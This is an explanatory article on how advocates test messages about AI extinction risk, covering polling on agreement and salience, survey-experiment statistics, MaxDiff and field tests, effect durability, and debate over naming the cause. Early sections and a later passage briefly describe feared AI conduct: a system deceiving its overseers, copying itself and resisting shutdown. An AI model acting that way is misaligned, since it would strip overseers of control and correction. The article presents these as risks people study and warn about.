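# Message testing and audience reach in communicating existential risk

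## Why do advocates who warn of human extinction test their messages?

Message testing means trying a message on a sample of its intended audience and measuring how people respond before a campaign spends money on it. Political parties and advertisers have done this for decades. Groups that want to reduce the risk of human extinction have taken it up more recently, and most of the messages they have tested since 2025 concern artificial intelligence (AI). Their difficulty is that by the autumn of 2026 most Americans agreed in polls that AI might destroy humanity, but almost nobody brought up AI when asked what was wrong with the country.

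### Terms and people

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. This includes some futures that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity survives it. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one, because humanity could recover.

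For AI, the worry centres on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes several feared routes to disaster. People might use powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. In the worst case, AI improves AI faster than anyone can follow, and its makers lose control of the result.

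Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, supplied the money and staff for much of the early work on these risks. Many effective altruists also hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have a particular reason to fear extinction, because it would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing. People can oppose extinction without that argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and anyone who believes him has reason to fear for their own life.

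Some of the advocates are researchers, including some who work for the companies they warn about. Others belong to protest groups such as PauseAI or political organisations such as Humans First. A few hold elected office, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

### Why the field avoided the public

For years, many of these advocates thought public attention would do harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) gives the fullest account of their reasons ("normies" is slang for people outside a subculture). They feared that talk of superintelligence would make companies and governments want to build it first. They also believed that a few able researchers with enough money and computing power could solve the problem, and that a private meeting with a policymaker was worth more than a newspaper article. They worried that if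 they spoke about jobs or surveillance, lawmakers would address those issues and drop existential risk from legislation.

The article argues for a broad coalition and strongly criticizes the old strategy, but it concedes that the fear of a race had some basis. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to the bestseller lists, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, now one of the companies in the race.

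Staying silent also had drawbacks. It left the public debate to others, including Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees that has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. The public barely knew that the AI safety field existed. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos and other content about AI safety, summed up the usual response to the field as "Who are you guys?" Some insiders had seen the problem earlier. In a survey about two years before the article, 17 prominent AI safety experts described the mistakes they thought their community was making. Their most common complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity.

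In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems for six months, and in May scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both texts reached newspapers, but experts wrote them and debated them. In September 2026 the argument reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and according to Axios it drew over 110 million views. Hubinger backed him in public: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Many readers thought this was a blunder, and others thought it was fear marketing by a company weeks away from selling shares to the public. Within days Sanders and Steve Bannon, the far-right former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined a Washington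 forum called "The Pro-Human Assembly", which Common Dreams covered. After that month advocates could no longer decide whether the public would hear about extinction, but they could still decide what to add to the message.

### Five things a campaign can want

A campaign that says it wants to "raise awareness" could mean any of five things. Reach is how many people, and which people, see or hear a message and keep paying attention to it. Understanding is whether those people can later explain what the message claims and why. Agreement is whether they think the claim is true or support the policy that goes with it. Salience is how high they rank the issue among the problems that matter to them. Action is what they then do, such as voting on the issue, writing to a representative, joining a group or giving money.

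A campaign can reach people who understand and agree with its message without making the issue salient to them or getting them to act. A nurse might watch a whole video about superintelligence, be able to explain why a system might resist being switched off, and think the danger is real, but still vote based on hospital bills and never mention AI to anyone. These five outcomes also need not happen in order. A man who fights the data centre planned for the next field is acting on AI, though he may never have heard the argument about extinction.

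### Agreement is high, and depends on the wording

The firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. While 48% said that AI was already good enough and that development should pause, 31% wanted it to continue.

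The 63% includes people who answered "moderate", which a person who thinks extinction improbable can honestly choose. Without them, the figure is 37%. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters the magazine polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The events of the summer don't easily explain the difference, since a Yahoo and YouGov poll of October 2025, reported by Android Central, had already found that 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The sequence of 53%, 27% and 63% over eleven months is a poor guide to changes in opinion because the polls differed in their questions, answer options and samples, which probably accounts for most of the movement.

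Interpreting support for a pause requires the same caution. Politico's respondents chose between pausing and carrying on, while a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in the same week also asked about slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Some of the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll may therefore only want to slow AI.

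### Salience is low, and lower the more people must choose

Pollsters measure salience in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the method. The most lenient method lets people rate each issue separately, so they can call every issue important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, but it was only a point or two below gun policy and abortion, and slightly above climate policy. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in the same month had similar results. Around four in ten voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, compared with about eight in ten for the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs,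 Iran war* (2026).

AI ranks lower when pollsters list more issues or let respondents choose fewer. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, an early 2026 slide deck from a firm that tests how messages affect support for Democrats, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues, although no other issue had risen as much in a year. When The Argument asked voters for their top two issues, 6% included AI. Gallup's interviewers offer no list and instead write down whatever people name as the most important problem facing the country. In the July 2026 survey of 1,200 adults by Gallup (2026), 28% named the government or poor leadership and 28% an economic problem. Fewer than 1% named the advance of computers or technology, the category nearest to AI. That category did not pass 1% in any month from January to July, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has it at 1% in the two readings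 since. It may miss some concern about AI, since someone who expects a machine to take their job may answer "jobs". Still, the category's share barely changed in the weeks when extinction filled the news.

The poll by The Argument is the most useful of these because it measured agreement and salience in the same people. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but a quarter of all voters thought so and did not put AI in their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. They make up roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI that high. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded, but it suggests that believing extinction is likely does little to raise the priority a voter gives AI, and that most of the few voters who do rank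 AI high are concerned about something other than extinction.

The magazine's phrase "don't care" overstates the data. A voter limited to two issues may choose prices and healthcare and still care a great deal about a third. When asked about AI alone, most people express concern. About eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and 64% think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People can also fear an issue more than they prioritize it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money.

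Voters differ by party more on how much AI matters to their vote than on whether it is dangerous. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, a gap of 10 points. In Pew's survey, 54% of voters who prefer Democratic candidates and 34% of those who prefer Republicans called AI very important to their vote, a gap of 20 points. A message that persuades Republicans of the danger may therefore do little to make AI matter more to their vote.

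It is unclear whether any message can raise salience. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that AI, too, will become salient only after a crisis. If they are right, advocates can at most settle beforehand what people will think the crisis means and which remedy they will favor.

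### Reach without understanding, agreement without action

Coxon's 110 million views are a crude measure of reach, because a view count does not show who looked or for how long, or what they understood. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had given those odds for its next aircraft. Politico's figures may reflect the same gap. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose warnings are among the best known, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. The 17% of Americans who answered "almost certain" are far more pessimistic than he is, and probably few of them reached that view by following his reasoning. They may be expressing dread, or distrust of the companies.

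Action lags furthest behind. Transformer reports that a March 2026 protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with placards that an outsider would have struggled to understand. The protest came before the September alarm, so later marches may do better. But agreement alone doesn't show people what to do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the press about the AP-NORC poll, fears for his job and brought up *The Terminator* unprompted. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

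Some people also take action that no responsible campaign wants. In April 2026 police arrested a twenty-year-old over a firebomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had written about existential risk online and posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation.

Advocates cannot work out from these polls which message to use, because a poll records what people think at one moment and cannot separate those whom a warning persuaded from those who were already worried. The advocates' own instincts are a weak substitute when their vocabulary and background differ so much from their audience's. They therefore test their messages to help them make three choices.

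One reason is to decide what to say. Advocates can warn of extinction outright, or begin with AI harms that are present or close, such as job loss or damage to children. Alex McCoy of Humans First favours starting from what people feel now, and adds, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The old worry that existential risk will get lost along the way applies directly to his approach.

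Advocates also have to choose whom to work with. Unions, churches and opponents of data centres have members and local standing that the safety field lacks. But these groups have their own aims, and a partner that brings many supporters will expect a say in the demands.

Advocates must also decide how openly to give their reasons. An advocate who fears extinction can campaign on jobs without ever mentioning it. People may listen, but only until someone asks who funds the campaign. Suspicion is already common. About half of the respondents to Politico's survey thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

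## How is a message tested, and what can each kind of test show?

Suppose an advocacy group has made a one-minute video warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, and wants to know whether the video makes people support a law against building superintelligence. The group needs to compare support among people who watched the video with the support those same people would have shown if they had not. It cannot observe the second figure, because those people have already watched the video. The better kinds of test use a substitute for the missing figure, while the cheaper kinds do without one.

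### Asking people about the message

The simplest test is a liking rating. Researchers show people a phrase, description or video, ask how much they like it or how convincing they find it, and average the answers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies public attitudes to effective altruism and related causes, used such ratings to compare names for the field. In one study, it randomly split about 2,100 American adults into three groups of roughly 700. One group rated names alone, another rated descriptions alone, and the third rated names and descriptions together.

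Ratings are useful for choosing a name, since a name that people dislike on sight is a handicap, but they are a weaker guide to persuasion. People enjoy hearing what they already believe, and they can dislike a warning that changes their minds. Citing earlier research, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) notes that messages people view favourably are often more persuasive, but that making people view a message more favourably does not necessarily change their attitudes.

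Studies from early in the Covid-19 pandemic show how ratings can mislead. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher for persuasiveness than a control message. The researchers then showed four messages to separate groups. All four made people more willing to follow health advice than no message did, but across three studies, none consistently did better than a standard public health message.

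Campaigns often ask about change directly: "Does this video make you more or less likely to support the law?" To answer accurately, respondents have to know what they would have thought without the video. Someone who already supported the law may well say "more likely" because no other answer lets them express support, and an opponent may say "less likely" to express opposition. If 60% choose the first answer and 15% the second, the 45-point gap doesn't measure the video's effect, and the video may not have changed opinion at all.

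A survey that asks the same question before and after the video spares people this guesswork. If support rises from 48% to 56%, the group knows that some answers changed, but not why. Some participants will have worked out what the researchers hope to hear. Others will have first thought about the subject when they read the first question, and might have changed their answer after any video. When days pass between the two questions, news can also affect the answers. A group that measured opinion at the start and end of September 2026 would have credited its own videos with any effect of Coxon's resignation.

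### Comparing groups formed by chance

A randomised survey experiment provides the missing comparison. A computer randomly assigns each participant to watch either the video or something unrelated, and everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics, news exposure and everything else, including things nobody measured. Swayable, a company that runs such tests for American campaigns, shows its control group a public service announcement on, for example, smoking or texting while driving.

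The treatment effect is a difference in means:

effect = average among those who saw the message − average among those who did not

Another draw of participants would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error describes how much the estimate would typically vary from draw to draw:

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the message and control groups, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of their answers, which measure how widely the answers spread around each group's average. If the test were repeated many times, the estimate would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

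For a yes/no question on which opinion is split near 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5. With 700 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.25/700 + 0.25/700) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 5.2 points here. To get a significant result in 80% of repetitions, a standard known as 80% power, they need a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 7.5 points.

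Turning the formula around gives the number of people needed to find an effect of size d, written as a proportion:

people per group = 2 × 0.25 × 2.8² / d²

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. The costs below assume $2.50 per participant, the price that *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) cites from practitioners.

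| Smallest effect reliably found | People per group | Cost of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 700 | $3,500 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | $8,000 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | $22,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | $49,000 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | $196,000 |

A small test that finds "no significant effect" may therefore have missed a useful one. If the estimate is a gain of 2 points with 700 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Rethink Priorities likewise thought its own samples were large enough to identify only relatively large differences.

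Asking the question beforehand still helps, provided the researchers also randomise. People's first answers predict their later ones, so researchers can remove much of the variation that has nothing to do with the video. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of participants needed. Some researchers used to fear that the first question would change how people respond to the message. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an influential study that found no such bias and a large gain in precision. They then varied the design of six classic experiments across three samples of American adults, and concluded that measuring people's answers more than once is better for most survey experiments.

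The meaning of a test result depends on the control. A 3-point gain over an unrelated video shows that the message is better than saying nothing, while the same gain over the group's current message shows that it would be an improvement on what the group already uses. The four Covid messages did better than the first kind of control but not the second.

Even a randomised test can give a biased result if a message makes some people quit. An extinction video might frighten some viewers into closing the survey, and the remaining viewers would then be calmer than the control group even if the video had persuaded no one. Hewitt and colleagues could check for this in only 22 of the surveys they analysed. In those surveys, about 4% of participants left after seeing their video, and the choice of video significantly affected the completion rate in only one survey.

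Survey experiments also give the message an attentive audience it may not get elsewhere. Participants have agreed to take part and usually get something in return, so the test measures how the video affects people who watch it, but not whether people would choose to watch it on their own.

### Why the winning message disappoints

Groups usually test several messages at once. Suppose a team tests 18 messages on 700 people each and compares them all with a single control group of 700. Even if every message truly adds 2 points, the estimates will differ by chance. The average in each message group has a standard error of 1.89 points, and the largest of 18 such sampling errors will on average be 1.82 standard errors above zero. The top-scoring message will therefore appear to add about 2 + 1.82 × 1.89 = 5.4 points, nearly three times its true effect, and people will probably look for reasons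 it won even though it won by chance.

The shared control group creates another risk. If its members happen to be unusually hostile to the law, all 18 messages will look more persuasive than they are, so the team can't treat agreement among the results as evidence that the messages work.

Reporting only significant results also exaggerates a message's effect. If the true effect is 2 points, a single test with 700 people per group will detect it about one time in nine, and only when the measured gain is at least 5.2 points. A reader who sees only those results will think the message is more than twice as strong as it is.

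In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a message appealing to reciprocity initially appeared effective. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, the message was not significantly better than the control. They thought the first result might have been a false positive, but could not rule out that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime.

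Choosing the apparent winner still makes sense when messages really do differ. Suppose the 18 true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the winner will then appear to add 5.9 points but truly add 2.9. While 5.9 would be a bad forecast of its effect, 2.9 is over 40% more than the team would gain on average by choosing at random. To learn how strong the winner is, the team has to test it again on new people.

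### Ranking messages against each other

MaxDiff asks for comparisons instead of ratings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used it to compare 18 messages about AI for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Each of their 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four of the messages, drawn at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each message thus appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score such a survey is to count:

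score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

Scores run from −1 to +1. A message that appeared 3,500 times, with 1,100 picks as best and 700 as worst, would score 0.11.

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that ratings let generous respondents give every message top marks and harsh ones mark every message down, while a forced choice makes both choose between messages. Choosing is also less tiring than putting 18 messages in order. Because each person judges many messages, the method produces a fairly precise ranking from a modest sample.

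The ranking is only relative, however. Each question produces one "best" pick and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores (best picks minus worst picks, divided by times shown) sum to zero, and some must be negative unless all are zero. Three messages might add 9, 8 and 7 points to support in a randomised experiment, yet the third could easily get a negative score in a MaxDiff of those three. Similarly, if eighteen messages persuade nobody, one will still rank first. A low rank for a warning of extinction would mean that people found the other messages more compelling, but the warning could still persuade a great many of them.

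The score also depends on which other messages are tested. If researchers add three strong messages about jobs, the other messages' scores will tend to fall, even though nobody thinks any worse of them. A message that half the respondents pick as best and half as worst gets the same score, zero, as a message nobody picks, but a movement looking for volunteers would much prefer the divisive one. When researchers use MaxDiff to ask people which message would make them act, the results share a weakness with self-reported change, because people are predicting their own behaviour.

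A dial test tracks how people react to a single message from moment to moment. Participants, often only a few dozen, turn a dial or move a slider between 0 and 100 as they watch, and software averages their positions every second. The average is shown as a line across the video, sometimes with separate lines for Democrats and Republicans. If the line drops at a certain phrase, the scriptwriter knows which phrase to re-examine. The research firm Engagious has used dial tests on messages about AI.

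Dial tests give detailed results from very few people. With 30 participants whose dial positions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average at any moment has a standard error of 3.7 points. For a subgroup of ten it is 6.3, so small dips mean little. Discomfort is also hard to interpret, because a frightening passage may lower the average and still be the part people remember the next day. Without a control group and a follow-up question, the session can't show that anyone changed their mind.

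### Counting what people do

Field tests show people messages where they would normally see them and count clicks, sign-ups, donations or calls to a representative. They can show whether people stop to look and whether they act afterwards. The EA Market Testing Team's *Goals/FAQ*, a planning document from a project that shares marketing research among effective altruist organisations, argues that a donation is stronger evidence of someone's beliefs than a survey answer because it costs them something. People may agree with a survey question to be polite or appear consistent, but having to give money tends to outweigh these motives. The team collected figures on the cost per click and per site visit on Facebook, YouTube and elsewhere, and found some benefit from aiming Facebook advertisements at people under 40 and at those interested in charitable causes.

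Few people act on a message, so a test that measures action needs a large audience. Suppose 1% of people click on one advertisement and 1.2%, a fifth more, click on another. To detect that difference with 80% power, a group must show each advertisement to about 43,000 people. If it counts sign-ups instead, at 1 and 1.2 per thousand, it needs about 430,000 people for each. Many groups therefore measure only clicks, which can come from curiosity or mockery. A headline announcing the end of humanity could get more clicks than a milder one but fewer sign-ups.

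Advertising platforms usually show each advertisement to the people their software predicts will respond to it. Two advertisements may therefore reach different audiences, and a difference in response may be due to the audiences rather than the messages. A group can avoid this problem by doing the random assignment itself, for instance by splitting its own mailing list at random or choosing towns by lot.

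Researchers can also run randomised field experiments and survey people afterwards. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, gathered 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail, advertising and similar contact, including nine they conducted with Working America, an affiliate of the American labour federation AFL-CIO. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Advocates who work on AI may be able to persuade more people, since party loyalty strongly influences votes in a general election and concern about AI differs less by party. But the finding is a reason not to expect a 3-point gain in a survey to carry over to votes.

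Hewitt and colleagues also expected effects to be much smaller in the field than in surveys. For one set of 2020 races, they divided survey effects by about 100 to estimate field effects, so a gain of about 1.5 points became 0.015 points. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirms this factor. It is based on estimates for television advertising and may not hold for a long conversation or a film about AI.

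### How long an effect lasts

Most survey experiments ask their questions within minutes of the message. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports 18 experiments in which participants answered again about ten days later, without seeing the message again. On average, about half of the initial effect remained.

The effects of information lasted longer than those of framing. In Coppock's account, people form an opinion by weighing several considerations. A frame makes one of them count for more, as when a message mentions job losses from AI to people who already know about them. Information adds a consideration they did not have. The weights soon return to what they were, but people remember some of what they learned. If the same holds for existential risk, an explanation of why an AI system might resist being switched off should affect opinions for longer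 than a slogan that reminds people of extinction.

Studies of single issues vary widely around Coppock's average. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that five opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month. This fits the idea that information endures, since opinion pieces supply arguments and facts at some length. Climate messages faded faster in *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of 2,588 people. After a week, 32% of the effect remained for people who saw one message, compared with 83% for those who saw three. But three messages did not persuade people more than one did, and by eight weeks the difference in durability had disappeared, with 6–8% of people still persuaded.

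Message effects fade at different rates, so the timing of a test can change which message scores higher. Suppose one message has an effect of 4 points today and 1 point next month, while another has an effect of 3 points today and 2 next month. Researchers who test only immediately will rank the first message higher, but a campaign trying to get people to vote a month from now should prefer the second.

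Checking whether an effect lasts takes far more participants than the original test. If an effect of 3 points shrinks to 1.5 in ten days, detecting the remaining effect requires about 17,400 people per group. Researchers also have to allow for participants who don't return for the follow-up. In one framing experiment that Coppock reviews, only about half returned, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit about 35,000 people per group at the start.

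### Whether experts can predict the result

Experienced campaigners' judgement does not appear to be a reliable substitute for paid testing. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared practitioners' forecasts with the measured effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. They ran survey experiments with 67,215 observations and collected 22,763 predictions from 1,524 practitioners. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes the practitioners as people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations. The practitioners did no better than laypeople, and according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, neither group did much better than chance.

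Expertise mattered more in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages about masks would compare with a baseline message. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts were somewhat related to the results, but all three groups overestimated the effects. Traders on a prediction market got four of six forecasts about Rethink Priorities' studies wrong.

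Evidence does not always correct such optimism. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, researchers told some forecasters that a pilot of the programme had produced no effect. Only those who claimed no expertise in the subject lowered their forecasts as expected. An advocate who has spent ten years thinking about superintelligence perhaps has the most reason to worry about this, because familiarity makes it harder to imagine hearing the argument for the first time.

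A cheaper substitute is to have a language model answer a survey in the role of, say, a 60-year-old Republican nurse. Such answers are also forecasts, and they need to be checked against randomised experiments on real people, preferably ones whose results could not have been in the model's training data. Ten thousand simulated answers give a very precise estimate of the model's average, but that average may still be far from the public's. A model trained before September 2026 would also be simulating people who had never heard of Coxon. Simulated respondents may help a group discard clumsy drafts, but they are poor evidence that a message changes minds.

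### How much testing is worth

The best evidence on the value of testing comes from the Swayable archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. It covers 146 experiments in which 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on about half a million people during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The researchers analysed every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results. This completeness matters because four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable.

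Participants rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The average advertisement moved these ratings by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. The researchers then estimated how much the advertisements' true effects varied, after accounting for sampling error. The standard deviations were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively (the 1.4 comes from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*). Advertisements 50% stronger than average were therefore common.

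Research assistants had coded the advertisements for tone, speaker, emotion, use of facts, production quality and many other features. Almost none of these predicted success consistently, so a campaign that applied rules learned in one contest to the next would have gone wrong. In 39 sets of comparisons, only one feature had significant effects in the same direction throughout. Pushier advertisements made people view the candidate more favourably in both groups of 2020 races, though they did not reliably win more votes. Within a single election, the features were sometimes useful. According to the corrected figures, the main ones together accounted for up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice in the lesser 2020 races, but for none of it in the presidential race.

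*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reaches a similar conclusion from a much wider range of persuasion research. The differences between versions of a message are small and vary greatly from case to case, even after researchers account for the circumstances. The article adds that this finding compares versions with each other, so two versions can be equally good and both persuade. Advocates should distrust any general rule that fear works, or never works, unless someone has tested it on their subject and audience.

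Hewitt and colleagues estimated the value of testing by simulating a Senate campaign that wins one vote for every $200 of advertising. Each advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and each test participant costs $2.50. With advertisements as varied as those in the archive, the campaign did best by spending 10–13% of its media budget on testing. With a budget of $1 million, it gained 1,581 votes on top of the roughly 5,000 it could expect without testing. With $5 million, it gained 15,197 on top of about 25,000. Large campaigns gain more because they can afford to test more advertisements on more people and then show the best one more often.

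All of this assumes that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and the field, so that those that do well in the survey also do well in the field. The researchers know of no direct test of that assumption. However, they cite work in which the messages that persuaded best in surveys also tended to have the largest effects on behaviour. They also reanalysed policy advertisements and found that those that did better in a first test tended to do better again six months later.

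An AI safety group with $50,000 can't just copy a Senate campaign's approach to testing. Testing five videos on 700 people each, with a control group, would cost $10,500, and making each video could cost more than the whole test. The group can test written scripts before filming, though a script leaves out the speaker's face and voice. It can also share results with other organisations. The EA Market Testing Team points out that each small organisation has little reason to pay for careful research when most of the benefit goes to others, even though they would collectively gain from it.

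Shared results become less useful as the public changes. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, eleven months before the Coxon affair put extinction in the headlines. Repeating their survey now would cost little compared with a campaign built on a ranking that may no longer hold.

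## Which name for the cause do people like?

Someone who works to stop AI from killing everyone can introduce that work as effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk reduction or global catastrophic risk reduction, or skip the umbrella terms and talk about AI safety and pandemics. "Longtermism" refers to a moral reason for the work, "existential risk" to a kind of event, and "AI safety" to a single field. The choice of name therefore affects which argument a newcomer hears first. Advocates argued for years about which name to use, with hardly any data.

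### Whether the argument needs future generations

By 2022 longtermism was becoming the movement's main public label. Large funds used it to describe themselves, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was about to publish a book defending it, *What We Owe the Future*. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, thought this was a mistake. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that was right, AI might kill people then under 50 and everyone they knew. Yet much of the movement's outreach began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today, and listeners put off by that question might never hear that their own lives were in danger.

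Alexander also doubted that the philosophy often changed what anyone should do. He imagined a case where it would, a choice between saving 1 billion people from poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive at the time. A longtermist also counts the people who would never be born because of the war, and so chooses the chance to prevent it. But Alexander admitted that he had invented the poverty option to make the two equal. He estimated that $30 million given to real charities saves about 7,000 lives, which is equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world. He thought $30 million could reduce the risk by much more than that, so the case for preventing extinction would hold even for people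 who ignored future generations.

Others reached the same conclusion. Two months earlier, Nanda (2022) had argued in *Post 45* that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI in his lifetime, and a 0.1% chance from biological threats, were enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommend. He saw no need for moral philosophy in the introduction. Claire Zabel later argued that people recruited to the work need not be effective altruists. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They also argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist argument, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

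MacAskill replied to Alexander as the first reviews of his own book came out. He distinguished strong longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be *the* key moral priority of our time, from the weaker view that it should be *a* key priority. The book promotes the weaker view, and he suspected that people liked it at least as much as talk of existential risk.

MacAskill's evidence included message tests by Rethink Priorities. One of the three best-performing messages used Covid to argue for preparing for threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that the odds of one's children or grandchildren facing such a threat were "uncomfortably high". The third, about a good future for our children's children and their children, did not mention danger. The tests support talking about risk and descendants together more than they support longtermism by itself. They also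 gave a reason not to lead with AI, which came last among about ten risks when people said how much the government should prepare for each. He added that many people on Twitter dismissed AI risk as a tech-industry fixation or a doomsday cult. That was a reasonable worry in 2022, but it is weaker now that most Americans tell pollsters they see at least a moderate risk from AI.

MacAskill's other objection would apply even if "existential risk" did best in every test. He wanted to promote goals rather than means, because people who share a goal can change their methods when the facts change. Someone who eats less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help animals. Similarly, someone who worries about AI only for their own sake might accept a small risk of death for a chance of immortality, and want AI to arrive sooner. A longtermist would be less willing to take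 that gamble, because it also puts every later generation at risk. Alexander partly agreed. He thought philosophers moved by longtermism should say so, but that they needed a different opening for everyone else.

Changing the cause's name may not remove its philosophical assumptions, however. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant school in the field defines existential risk as the loss of vast future value rather than extinction itself. They think this definition depends on utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. Alexander avoids the problem by using "existential risk" to mean, in effect, that everyone dies.

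### Three pilot studies

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of how the public responds to these names and ideas. In each, people used a seven-point scale to rate how much they liked a name or idea, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population.

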